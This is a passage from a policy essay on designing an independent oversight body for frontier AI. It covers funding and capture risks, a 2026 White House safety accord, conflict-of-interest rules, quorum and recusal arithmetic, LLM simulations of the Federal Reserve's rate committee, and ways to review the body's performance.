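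A body that includes company staff can also write better rules, because the people who know how companies train and test models work for those companies. Thomas adds that compulsory membership would stop careful developers from losing business to careless ones, since the same rules would bind everyone. But an ordinary government regulator could provide this advantage too, because it comes from the compulsion.

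### The objections

The main objection is to industry funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which earned their fees from the firms whose bonds they rated. They would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what counts as safe.

Thomas proposes charging suppliers of computing power instead of AI developers, so that no single developer's contribution matters much. This helps less than it seems to, because some of the largest suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop models. The plan offers better protection by having a statute set a minimum and a maximum for the charge, so that suppliers couldn't leave the body short of money after an unwelcome decision.

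FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving the public more seats. It has 12 public governors and ten from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. A small drift would be enough. If all 22 governors vote, a new rule needs 12 votes. Suppose the ten industry governors oppose a strict rule together, and each public governor independently has a 10 per cent chance of siding with them. The rule passes only if all 12 public governors support it:

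0.9¹² ≈ 28%.

With 15 public governors and seven from the industry, the chance would be 94 per cent. Thomas points out that each AI company wants its rivals to face scrutiny, so the companies might not vote together. But they share an interest in defeating rules that would cost all of them money.

How the independent governors are chosen may matter as much as how many there are. Thomas wants every candidate to win a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. That would produce governors the industry respects, but it would also let the companies reject anyone they expected to be strict. Bankers lost a much weaker form of this power in 2010. Until then, they had three of the nine votes on a Reserve Bank president and no veto.

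FINRA's record also raises the worry that large firms would dominate. Kahn reports that whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. A former head of enforcement said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label firms "restricted", it labelled none, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has an interest in finding fault, but it relied on public records that others can check. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and each large developer would be far harder to discipline in a body with only a dozen.

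Self-regulation may also come under government oversight. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Congress expanded the SEC's power over the brokers' own regulators in 1975, after gaps had emerged in their work. Courts also limit private bodies' use of public power. A federal appeals court recently concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could block releases would face the same demand for government review, and would lose some of the speed its supporters promise.

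Cato instead proposes several smaller private bodies, such as one for cyber risks and another for biology, each under the federal agency that knows the subject. The government would make any decision to punish a company or keep a model off the market, or would review it before it took effect. Companies would then gain less by capturing any one body. But Cato acknowledges that developers might try to bring a model before the most lenient one. That danger would be greater under an earlier plan. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that competing private bodies offer oversight, which developers could choose to accept in exchange for legal protection. The plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a body that needs developers to sign up has a reason to be lenient.

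### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave.
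2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance, but there is no deadline for the audits themselves.

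Each company hires its own auditor, which normally means selecting and paying the firm, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The companies will also write the first standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if they were intended to do too little.

Under the accord, unlike in Gujarat, the auditor reports to independent directors as well as to managers. Since 2002, US law has made such directors responsible for hiring and paying the financial auditors of listed companies. If the board committees did the same for AI audits, executives would find it harder to replace an auditor who reported bad news. But the directors would still owe their loyalty to the company and might prefer to keep a serious finding private.

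Other industry plans also let the developer choose its auditor. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says large developers should retain an independent auditor every year. Google would let companies respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalises the report, which would then go to the regulator in confidence. It is reasonable to give companies time to fix a security flaw before others learn of it. The auditor could send the regulator both the first draft and the final version to stop companies from negotiating the findings away.

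The six companies could improve the accord without waiting for Congress. Each could pay the same amount into a fund, and a neutral administrator could draw auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms, excluding any that do other work for the company being audited. The administrator could also pay a second team to repeat a few tests.

### Remedies and what they cost

No single rule covers all five routes, and every remedy makes something else harder.

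| Remedy | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on current ties | A member who profits when a company does well | Excludes many people who know the newest models |
| Cooling-off period before joining | Loyalty to a recent employer | Members' inside knowledge is older |
| Cooling-off period after leaving | Votes meant to win a job | Fewer candidates, unless the body pays them to wait |
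| Recusal (sitting out a case) | A tie to one company | Fewer votes, and perhaps no quorum |
| Non-voting industry seats | Companies that vote on their own models | Companies can still sway the discussion |
| Pooled funding | A threat by one company to stop paying | Companies may press together for a smaller budget |
| Guaranteed model access | A company that hides or delays evidence | More people who could leak or steal secrets |

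Bans on current ties to the companies are the simplest rules to check, and the EU's scientific panel has one, but strict rules can make it hard to find qualified members. Starting in 2007, Congress made the FDA grant fewer exceptions to experts with conflicts of interest, then dropped the limit in 2012 after complaints that committees couldn't find enough qualified people. A ban should therefore cover jobs, consulting fees, advisory boards and shares, but probably not every research grant that a member's university has received. Former employees who own shares in a company that isn't publicly traded may be unable to sell them, so they would have to sit out cases involving that company.

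A permanent ban on people with past ties to the companies would go too far. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director left after about three months. A permanent ban treats someone who left a laboratory in protest five years ago the same as someone who left on good terms last month. A two-year ban is a reasonable compromise, though a company's methods can change a great deal in that time.

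A waiting period after members leave office would be harder on them, but the body could compensate them. In a council of nine with six-year terms, an average of 1.5 members leave each year. Paying each of them half of a $1 million annual salary for two years would cost about $1.5 million a year, compared with FINRA's yearly budget of $1.3 billion.

A non-voting seat limits a company's influence less than it appears to. At the Fed, regional presidents without a vote had almost as much measured influence on interest rates as those with one. A company's representative should therefore answer factual questions and leave before members discuss the case.

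The council and its auditors need separate rules on money. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concentrates on the auditors. It would pass all fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit the share of income that an auditor can get from one developer, and make auditors rotate. The limit would have to be set carefully because the market is so small. With a limit of 20 per cent, an auditor with no other work would need at least five developers as clients, and would then know the secrets of most of the industry.

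ARI would begin with government examiners and add private ones only if a strong market developed. In the final stage, each developer would choose one accredited auditor for each kind of risk, and the government would assign another. Any marked difference between their findings would lead to a review. Comparing the findings would also give the regulator evidence that nobody has now about whether auditors are consistently more lenient when developers choose them.

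Access needs a legal duty or a contract, because rules about who serves on the body can't create it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest agreements that last several years and combine funding with access, including access to models that companies use only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw one and keep the other. They also warn that a body with access to every laboratory's unreleased models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Having testers work on the companies' own secure computers would be safer than collecting the models in one place.

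Deadlines can weaken even guaranteed access. OpenAI proposes that if government evaluators don't finish on time, the developer should be free to release the model. This protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, but it could also reward a company for answering questions slowly. The clock should start only once the evaluators have everything they asked for, and pause whenever they are waiting on the company.

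### When recusals leave too few members

Suppose the council of nine needs six members present to make a decision, and a company submits a new model. The member who knows model training still owns shares in the company from an old job there. The expert on testing works for an institute with a contract from the company. The security expert's spouse is one of its engineers, and the statistician has just received a research grant from it. All four rightly sit out, which leaves five members and no quorum. If a company may release a model unless the council objects, it can release this one even if all five remaining members think it dangerous.

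The problem quickly becomes common as ties grow more frequent. The table assumes that each member is equally likely to have a tie to the company, independently of the others. The last column adds three alternates, who are just as likely to have ties and whom the council can call on when members sit out.

| Chance that a member has a tie | No quorum with nine members | No quorum with three alternates |
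|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 20% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 27% | 4% |

Council members would have more ties to the largest developers, which employ and fund the most people, so the council would be most likely to lose its quorum on the models that matter most.

Recusals can distort a decision even when enough members remain to hold a vote. Suppose three of the council's nine members sit out, and the other six judge independently and are each right seven times in ten. If the rules still require five votes to hold a model back, the council will miss 58 per cent of dangerous models, compared with 10 per cent when all nine vote. If the rules require only three of the six, it will miss 7 per cent but also hold back 26 per cent of safe models. The founders should write the threshold as a share of the members who take part, and choose that share with both errors in mind.

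Lowering the quorum would avoid deadlock, but four or five people might then decide on a model when none of them understood its main danger. Alternates are better if the founders appoint them in advance and match them to the members' fields. The Fed already has alternates for its voting presidents. If there are still too few members, the council could extend the review by two weeks while the appointers find temporary replacements. The model should stay on hold during the extension.

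A company could also use the recusal rule to remove a strict member from a case, for instance by offering a grant to that member's university shortly before submitting a model. The council should bar developers from starting financial dealings with members or their employers in the six months before a submission and while a case is open. If a company breaks the rule, the member should disclose the offer, turn down any personal benefit and stay on the case unless the panel of retired judges that handles removals decides otherwise.

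## Checking whether the design works

Most of these design rules rest on assumed accuracies or on evidence from other kinds of committee, so founders should expect some of them to fail. A trial run can expose some faults before the body takes its first case, but others will appear only in its records.

### Trial runs on past releases

Founders could collect the evidence that existed before each of about 20 past model releases and give it to nine stand-in experts, who would vote separately in writing. Someone would then apply the draft rules to those votes many times, with different members treated as absent, recused or non-voting, and count how often the outcome changed.

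Two of the nine members can be absent in 36 different combinations, and the table gives the share of these that change the outcome.

| Votes to hold the model, out of nine | Rule always requires five votes | Rule requires a majority of those taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 42% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose that in the 20 cases, two models get six votes for a hold, three get five, three get four, and the rest aren't close. If a hold always requires five votes, two absences change 3.3 outcomes on average, all from hold to release. If it requires a majority of those taking part, two absences change 1.7 outcomes on average, split equally between the two directions. Founders should therefore record the direction of each change as well as the number of changes.

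Recusals don't happen at random, so the trial should also use the candidates' real ties to each company. If the same three people would have to sit out every case from the largest developer, the founders need to know that before appointing them.

In a trial run on past releases, stand-ins may remember how a release turned out, which would make their judgement look better than it is. Founders could disguise the models and add a few invented cases with a known flaw, such as a test report that covers only a weakened version of the model. But stand-ins face no lobbying and have no future job at stake, so a trial run is a better test of the rules than of how real members would behave.

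### Committees made of AI agents

Researchers have simulated the FOMC with language models, each playing one member. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early example, split a meeting into five stages. The system in *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) was right about 93.75 per cent of decisions in 2023 and 2024. With eight scheduled meetings a year, that would be 15 out of 16.

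The most detailed test is in Kazinnik and Sinclair's *FOMC In Silico* (2026). They gave each of 12 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o the economic data available before each meeting and a profile of a real voter, drawn from biographies and public statements. Each agent chose a preferred interest rate. The agents then discussed the economy and interest rates, the simulated chair proposed a rate, and they voted. If most of them rejected the proposal, the median preference became the new rate.

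The table gives the average error in basis points.

| Method | All 218 meetings, 2000 to mid-2026 | The 74 meetings that changed the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| Same agents' opinions, combined without discussion | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Assuming no change | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| A standard formula (the Taylor rule) | 39.6 | 35.0 |

The simulation correctly predicted whether the Fed would raise, cut or hold interest rates at 91 per cent of meetings. It did worst when the Fed made unusually large moves, such as the 75-basis-point rises of 2022.

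These results make the simulation look more reliable than it is. Each simulated meeting started from the real previous rate, so mistakes couldn't build up. *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026), an ECB commentary on an earlier version, notes that accuracy was much lower without such help.

GPT-4o could also state 97 per cent of the past decisions from memory. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation didn't depend on this, because its average error was 8.2 points for meetings before the model's training data ended and 9.1 for those after. The simulation also did badly at famous meetings whose results the model could state. This is reasonable evidence, although only 22 meetings came after the cutoff.

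Real forecasts are a harder test. In April 2026 the simulation predicted a cut that month and a rise in June, but the Fed left rates unchanged both times. A corrected version gets both right, but only in hindsight. The researchers also listed forecasts of 3.75 per cent for September and October. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* that the Fed raised its range to 3.75–4 per cent in September and kept it there in October. Both forecasts were therefore an eighth of a point too low.

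One conclusion reversed between versions. According to Holm-Hadulla, in the March 2026 version the error was 29 per cent smaller with discussion than with a mechanical voting model. In the July version, the mechanical model was slightly more accurate. Discussion still made the agents agree more, since removing parts of it raised dissent by about 40 per cent.

### What simulations can tell founders

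Kazinnik and Sinclair also tested the effect of changing the committee. In an imagined period of high inflation and rising unemployment, they replaced four of the 12 members with well-known hawks or well-known doves. After four meetings, the interest rate was 168 basis points higher with the hawks. The direction of this result is unsurprising, because the agents' profiles describe them as hawks or doves. Changing the chair made almost no difference.

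In another experiment, a president secretly controlled the chair's proposal and demanded a cut of one percentage point. The other members voted the proposal down, and the demand had no effect. When the president made the demand publicly, the members' own views moved about a tenth of the way towards it. But the secret pressure failed partly because the researchers had set the rate to default to the median preference if a proposal failed. At the real FOMC, the old rate stays in force if no proposal passes, so a chair who wanted no change could gain from a deadlock.

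Recalculating all 218 meetings under majority, supermajority and unanimity rules barely changed the simulation's accuracy, because most meetings were not close enough for the rule to matter. A trial run for an AI body should therefore include many disputed cases, or almost any set of rules will appear to work.

A simulated AI council would be harder to trust than a simulated FOMC because there are no real council decisions to compare it with, whereas the FOMC simulation can be compared with 218. Holm-Hadulla also points out that the simulated Fed members all see the same information and choose only an interest rate. Members of an AI council may see different evidence and can attach conditions to a release. The simulated council members might also run on a model from a company that the council oversees.

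Simulations are better suited to finding gaps in the rules. Founders could run thousands of invented cases to look for deadlocks, missing quorums and conditions that contradict each other. People should then replay the cases that went wrong, because an agent may have misread a rule.

### Six warning signs

Once the body is working, an outside reviewer can track a few measures. An unusual figure on any of them could have an innocent explanation, so the reviewer should investigate further before drawing a conclusion.

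| Measure | Failure it may reveal | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the chair | Members defer to the chair | The chair proposes what most members already want | Whether members' written views before the meeting match their votes |
| Dissents by appointing authority | Members vote to please whoever appointed them | Appointers chose people with different expertise | Whether the gap grows when an appointer comments on a case |
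| Votes by past employer | Members favour a former employer | They know its models better | Whether they are also lenient towards its rivals |
| Time from evidence to decision | The body avoids hard votes or rushes reviews | Some cases are more difficult | Who caused each delay |
| Warnings later borne out | Members miss dangers or raise too many alarms | A warning led the company to fix the problem | What happened with similar models that lacked the fix |
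| Attendance by non-voters | Members without a vote lose interest | Few cases were in their field | Whether they attend when a case is in their field |

The reviewer should not turn these measures into targets, because a council that had to show a certain amount of dissent could easily stage some on cases that didn't matter.

A body can also have healthy figures while all its members share a blind spot. Archer and Levin give the example of the FOMC's meeting on 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when the committee left interest rates unchanged and issued a calm statement. They attribute such errors to groupthink, and note that the economists Robert Shiller and Raghuram Rajan had warned of growing financial dangers as early as 2005. The reviewer of an AI body could list serious warnings from outsiders and check whether members had discussed each one.

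### What two years of votes can reveal

Bobrov and colleagues found a 9.2-point effect of local unemployment in 896 FOMC votes, with a standard error of 3.8 points. A nine-member council that makes ten decisions a year would take about ten years to cast that many votes.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes. If the council's votes were as informative as the Fed's, the standard error after two years, or 180 votes, would be

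3.8 × √(896/180) ≈ 8.5 points.

An effect as large as the one at the Fed would then have only about a one in five chance of being statistically significant. A reviewer who found no significant effect after two years could not conclude that members were impartial.

The same problem affects votes by past employer. Suppose three of the nine members used to work for AI companies, and the other six vote to release a model half the time. The smallest gap that a reviewer would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, is roughly

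gap = 2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/a + 1/b)),

where *a* is the number of votes by the former employees and *b* the number by the others. After two years, *a* is 60 and *b* is 120, so the gap is 22 percentage points. The former employees would have to vote for release 72 per cent of the time.

Even this is optimistic, because members differ in strictness for reasons unrelated to their old jobs. In the last column of the table, these personal differences have an assumed standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

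| Years of records | Detectable gap if only past employment matters | Detectable gap with personal differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 points | 30 points |
| 5 | 14 points | 24 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 22 points |

The last column improves slowly because more votes from the same three people reveal little about former employees in general. Replacing members when their terms end would help, since it would add new people to the comparison.

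Two years of records would therefore probably reveal a very strong bias, like the 33-point gap for company advisers on the FDA's drug committees, but would probably miss a moderate one. The 10-point gap for members with financial interests only in the company would take ten years to detect, even if personal differences between members didn't matter.

### What individual estimates add

The council could learn more from the same cases if each member also recorded a probability that the model was dangerous. A vote shows only whether a member's estimate was above or below the level that would justify a hold. If four members put the risk at 4 per cent and the other five put it at 1 per cent, all nine could still vote for release, and the votes would not show the difference.

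A yes-or-no vote discards some of the information in a member's estimate. If members' estimates follow a bell curve on a suitable scale, one estimate carries as much information as about 1.6 votes when votes split evenly, and about 2.9 votes when they split nine to one. Two years of estimates would then give a reviewer about as much information as three to six years of votes, but the reviewer would still have only three former employees to study.

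Estimates also make it possible to check accuracy. Few models will cause a disaster, so members should also answer questions that have an early answer, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within 90 days. The reviewer can score each answer as

score = (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A member who says 20 per cent scores 0.04 if the safeguard holds and 0.64 if it fails, and lower scores are better.

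With five such questions per case, nine members would produce 900 scored answers in two years, about as many as the votes in the Fed study. Answers about the same model would often be right or wrong together, so they would contain less information than 900 separate cases. But they could show fairly soon whether a member is consistently overconfident.

### How an outside review changed Australia's committee

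Australia's 2023 review of its central bank shows how outsiders can change a committee's structure. In a background report for the review panel, Gai compared Australia's board with those in seven other countries. The board tended to include "captains of society", chosen with too little regard for whether they understood the economy. The bank's insiders and the Treasury representative held most of the power, which left little room for challenge. Many members stayed for 10 to 15 years, compared with terms of three to five years in the other countries.

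The review made 51 recommendations. According to The Adviser, the bank had adopted most of them by the time it published its first vote count in July 2025. It now had two boards instead of one. It made eight interest-rate decisions a year, down from 11, met for two days each time rather than one, and held a press conference after each decision.

The new Monetary Policy Board has since split several times. The table covers selected meetings.

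| Meeting | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | No change, at 3.85% | 6–3 |
| March 2026 | Rise of 25 basis points | 5–4 |
| May 2026 | Rise to 4.35% | 8–1 |
| June 2026 | No change | Unanimous |
| August 2026 | No change | Unanimous |
| November 2026 | Rise to 4.85% | 6–3 |

The March vote was the closest so far, as CommBank's *Split RBA opted for rate hike over war uncertainty* (2026) reported. The minority worried about how the war in the Middle East would affect growth and jobs. The governor, Michele Bullock, said all members agreed that another rise was needed and differed only on timing, according to Michael West Media's *RBA to air board’s disagreement in meeting minutes* (2026).

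Business News Australia's *RBA holds cash rate at 4.35pc* (2026) described the unanimous June vote as a sign that the board had become more united, and AICD (2026), an institute for company directors, reported another unanimous decision in August. In November, the three members in the minority feared that the economy was close to a sharper downturn (Tchetchenian, 2026, *RBA board members concerned economy on precipice of ‘sharper’ downturn*). They also thought earlier rises had not yet had their full effect, according to EconoTimes' *Australia’s Central Bank Minutes Show 6-3 Split on Rate Increase* (2026).

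These votes show that members are willing to oppose a decision, which was one aim of the reforms. They don't show whether members disagree more than they did on the old board, because the old board published no votes. Even if they do, no one can tell which reform caused it, since membership, meetings and publication all changed within a few years.

Inflation is not a clear test either. In the Reserve Bank of Australia's November *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* (2026), the board expected inflation to stay above its 2–3 per cent target range until late 2027, about nine months longer than it had forecast. It partly blamed higher fuel and commodity prices linked to the war, which no committee design could have prevented.

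Because the board publishes vote counts without names, the public can't tell whether the same people were in the minority each time. Nor can it compare how insiders and outsiders voted, or how different governments' appointees did. A reviewer of an AI body would need confidential access to named votes from the first day. If the body later changed its rules, it should make the changes one at a time where possible, so that the reviewer could see the effect of each.

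### What should trigger a redesign

Some failures are clear without statistics. An outside review should begin within 30 days if the body lacks a quorum for a major model, decides a case without evidence it had asked for, or approves a model that then causes serious harm. The review might still find that the members acted sensibly given what they knew.

An unusual figure on one of the six measures should lead only to a short inquiry. If the reviewer tests all six every year, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

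1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

If the measures are independent, the chance of two or more warning signs in the same year is only about 3 per cent, so two in one year would justify a full review.

The reviewer should recommend a redesign only after identifying the rule that contributed to the failure. Rerunning past cases under the proposed rule would show whether it would have helped and what else it would have changed. If the failure came from one careless member, a new structure would probably not fix it.

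Regular reviews are necessary because some failures produce no visible event. Archer and Levin also warn that politicians who lack an orderly way to influence a committee's strategy may turn to disruptive legal changes or informal pressure. An AI body could have its first full review after two years and another every three years. The first should focus on how members handled individual cases, since there would be too few votes to assess bias well.

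The body can change minor procedures, such as the order of speaking. Neither the body nor the official who appoints its members should decide its seats, voting thresholds or terms. For a national body, an independent audit office could choose the reviewer, and the legislature could vote on the recommendations after the reviewer publishes them. For an international body, a supermajority of member countries could decide. A company can usually redesign its own oversight committee, which is one reason not to rely on such a committee alone.

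A government that disliked a decision to hold a model might order a redesign to punish the body by replacing the members who made the decision. New rules should therefore apply only to models that companies submit after the rules take effect, and existing members should keep their seats until their terms end.
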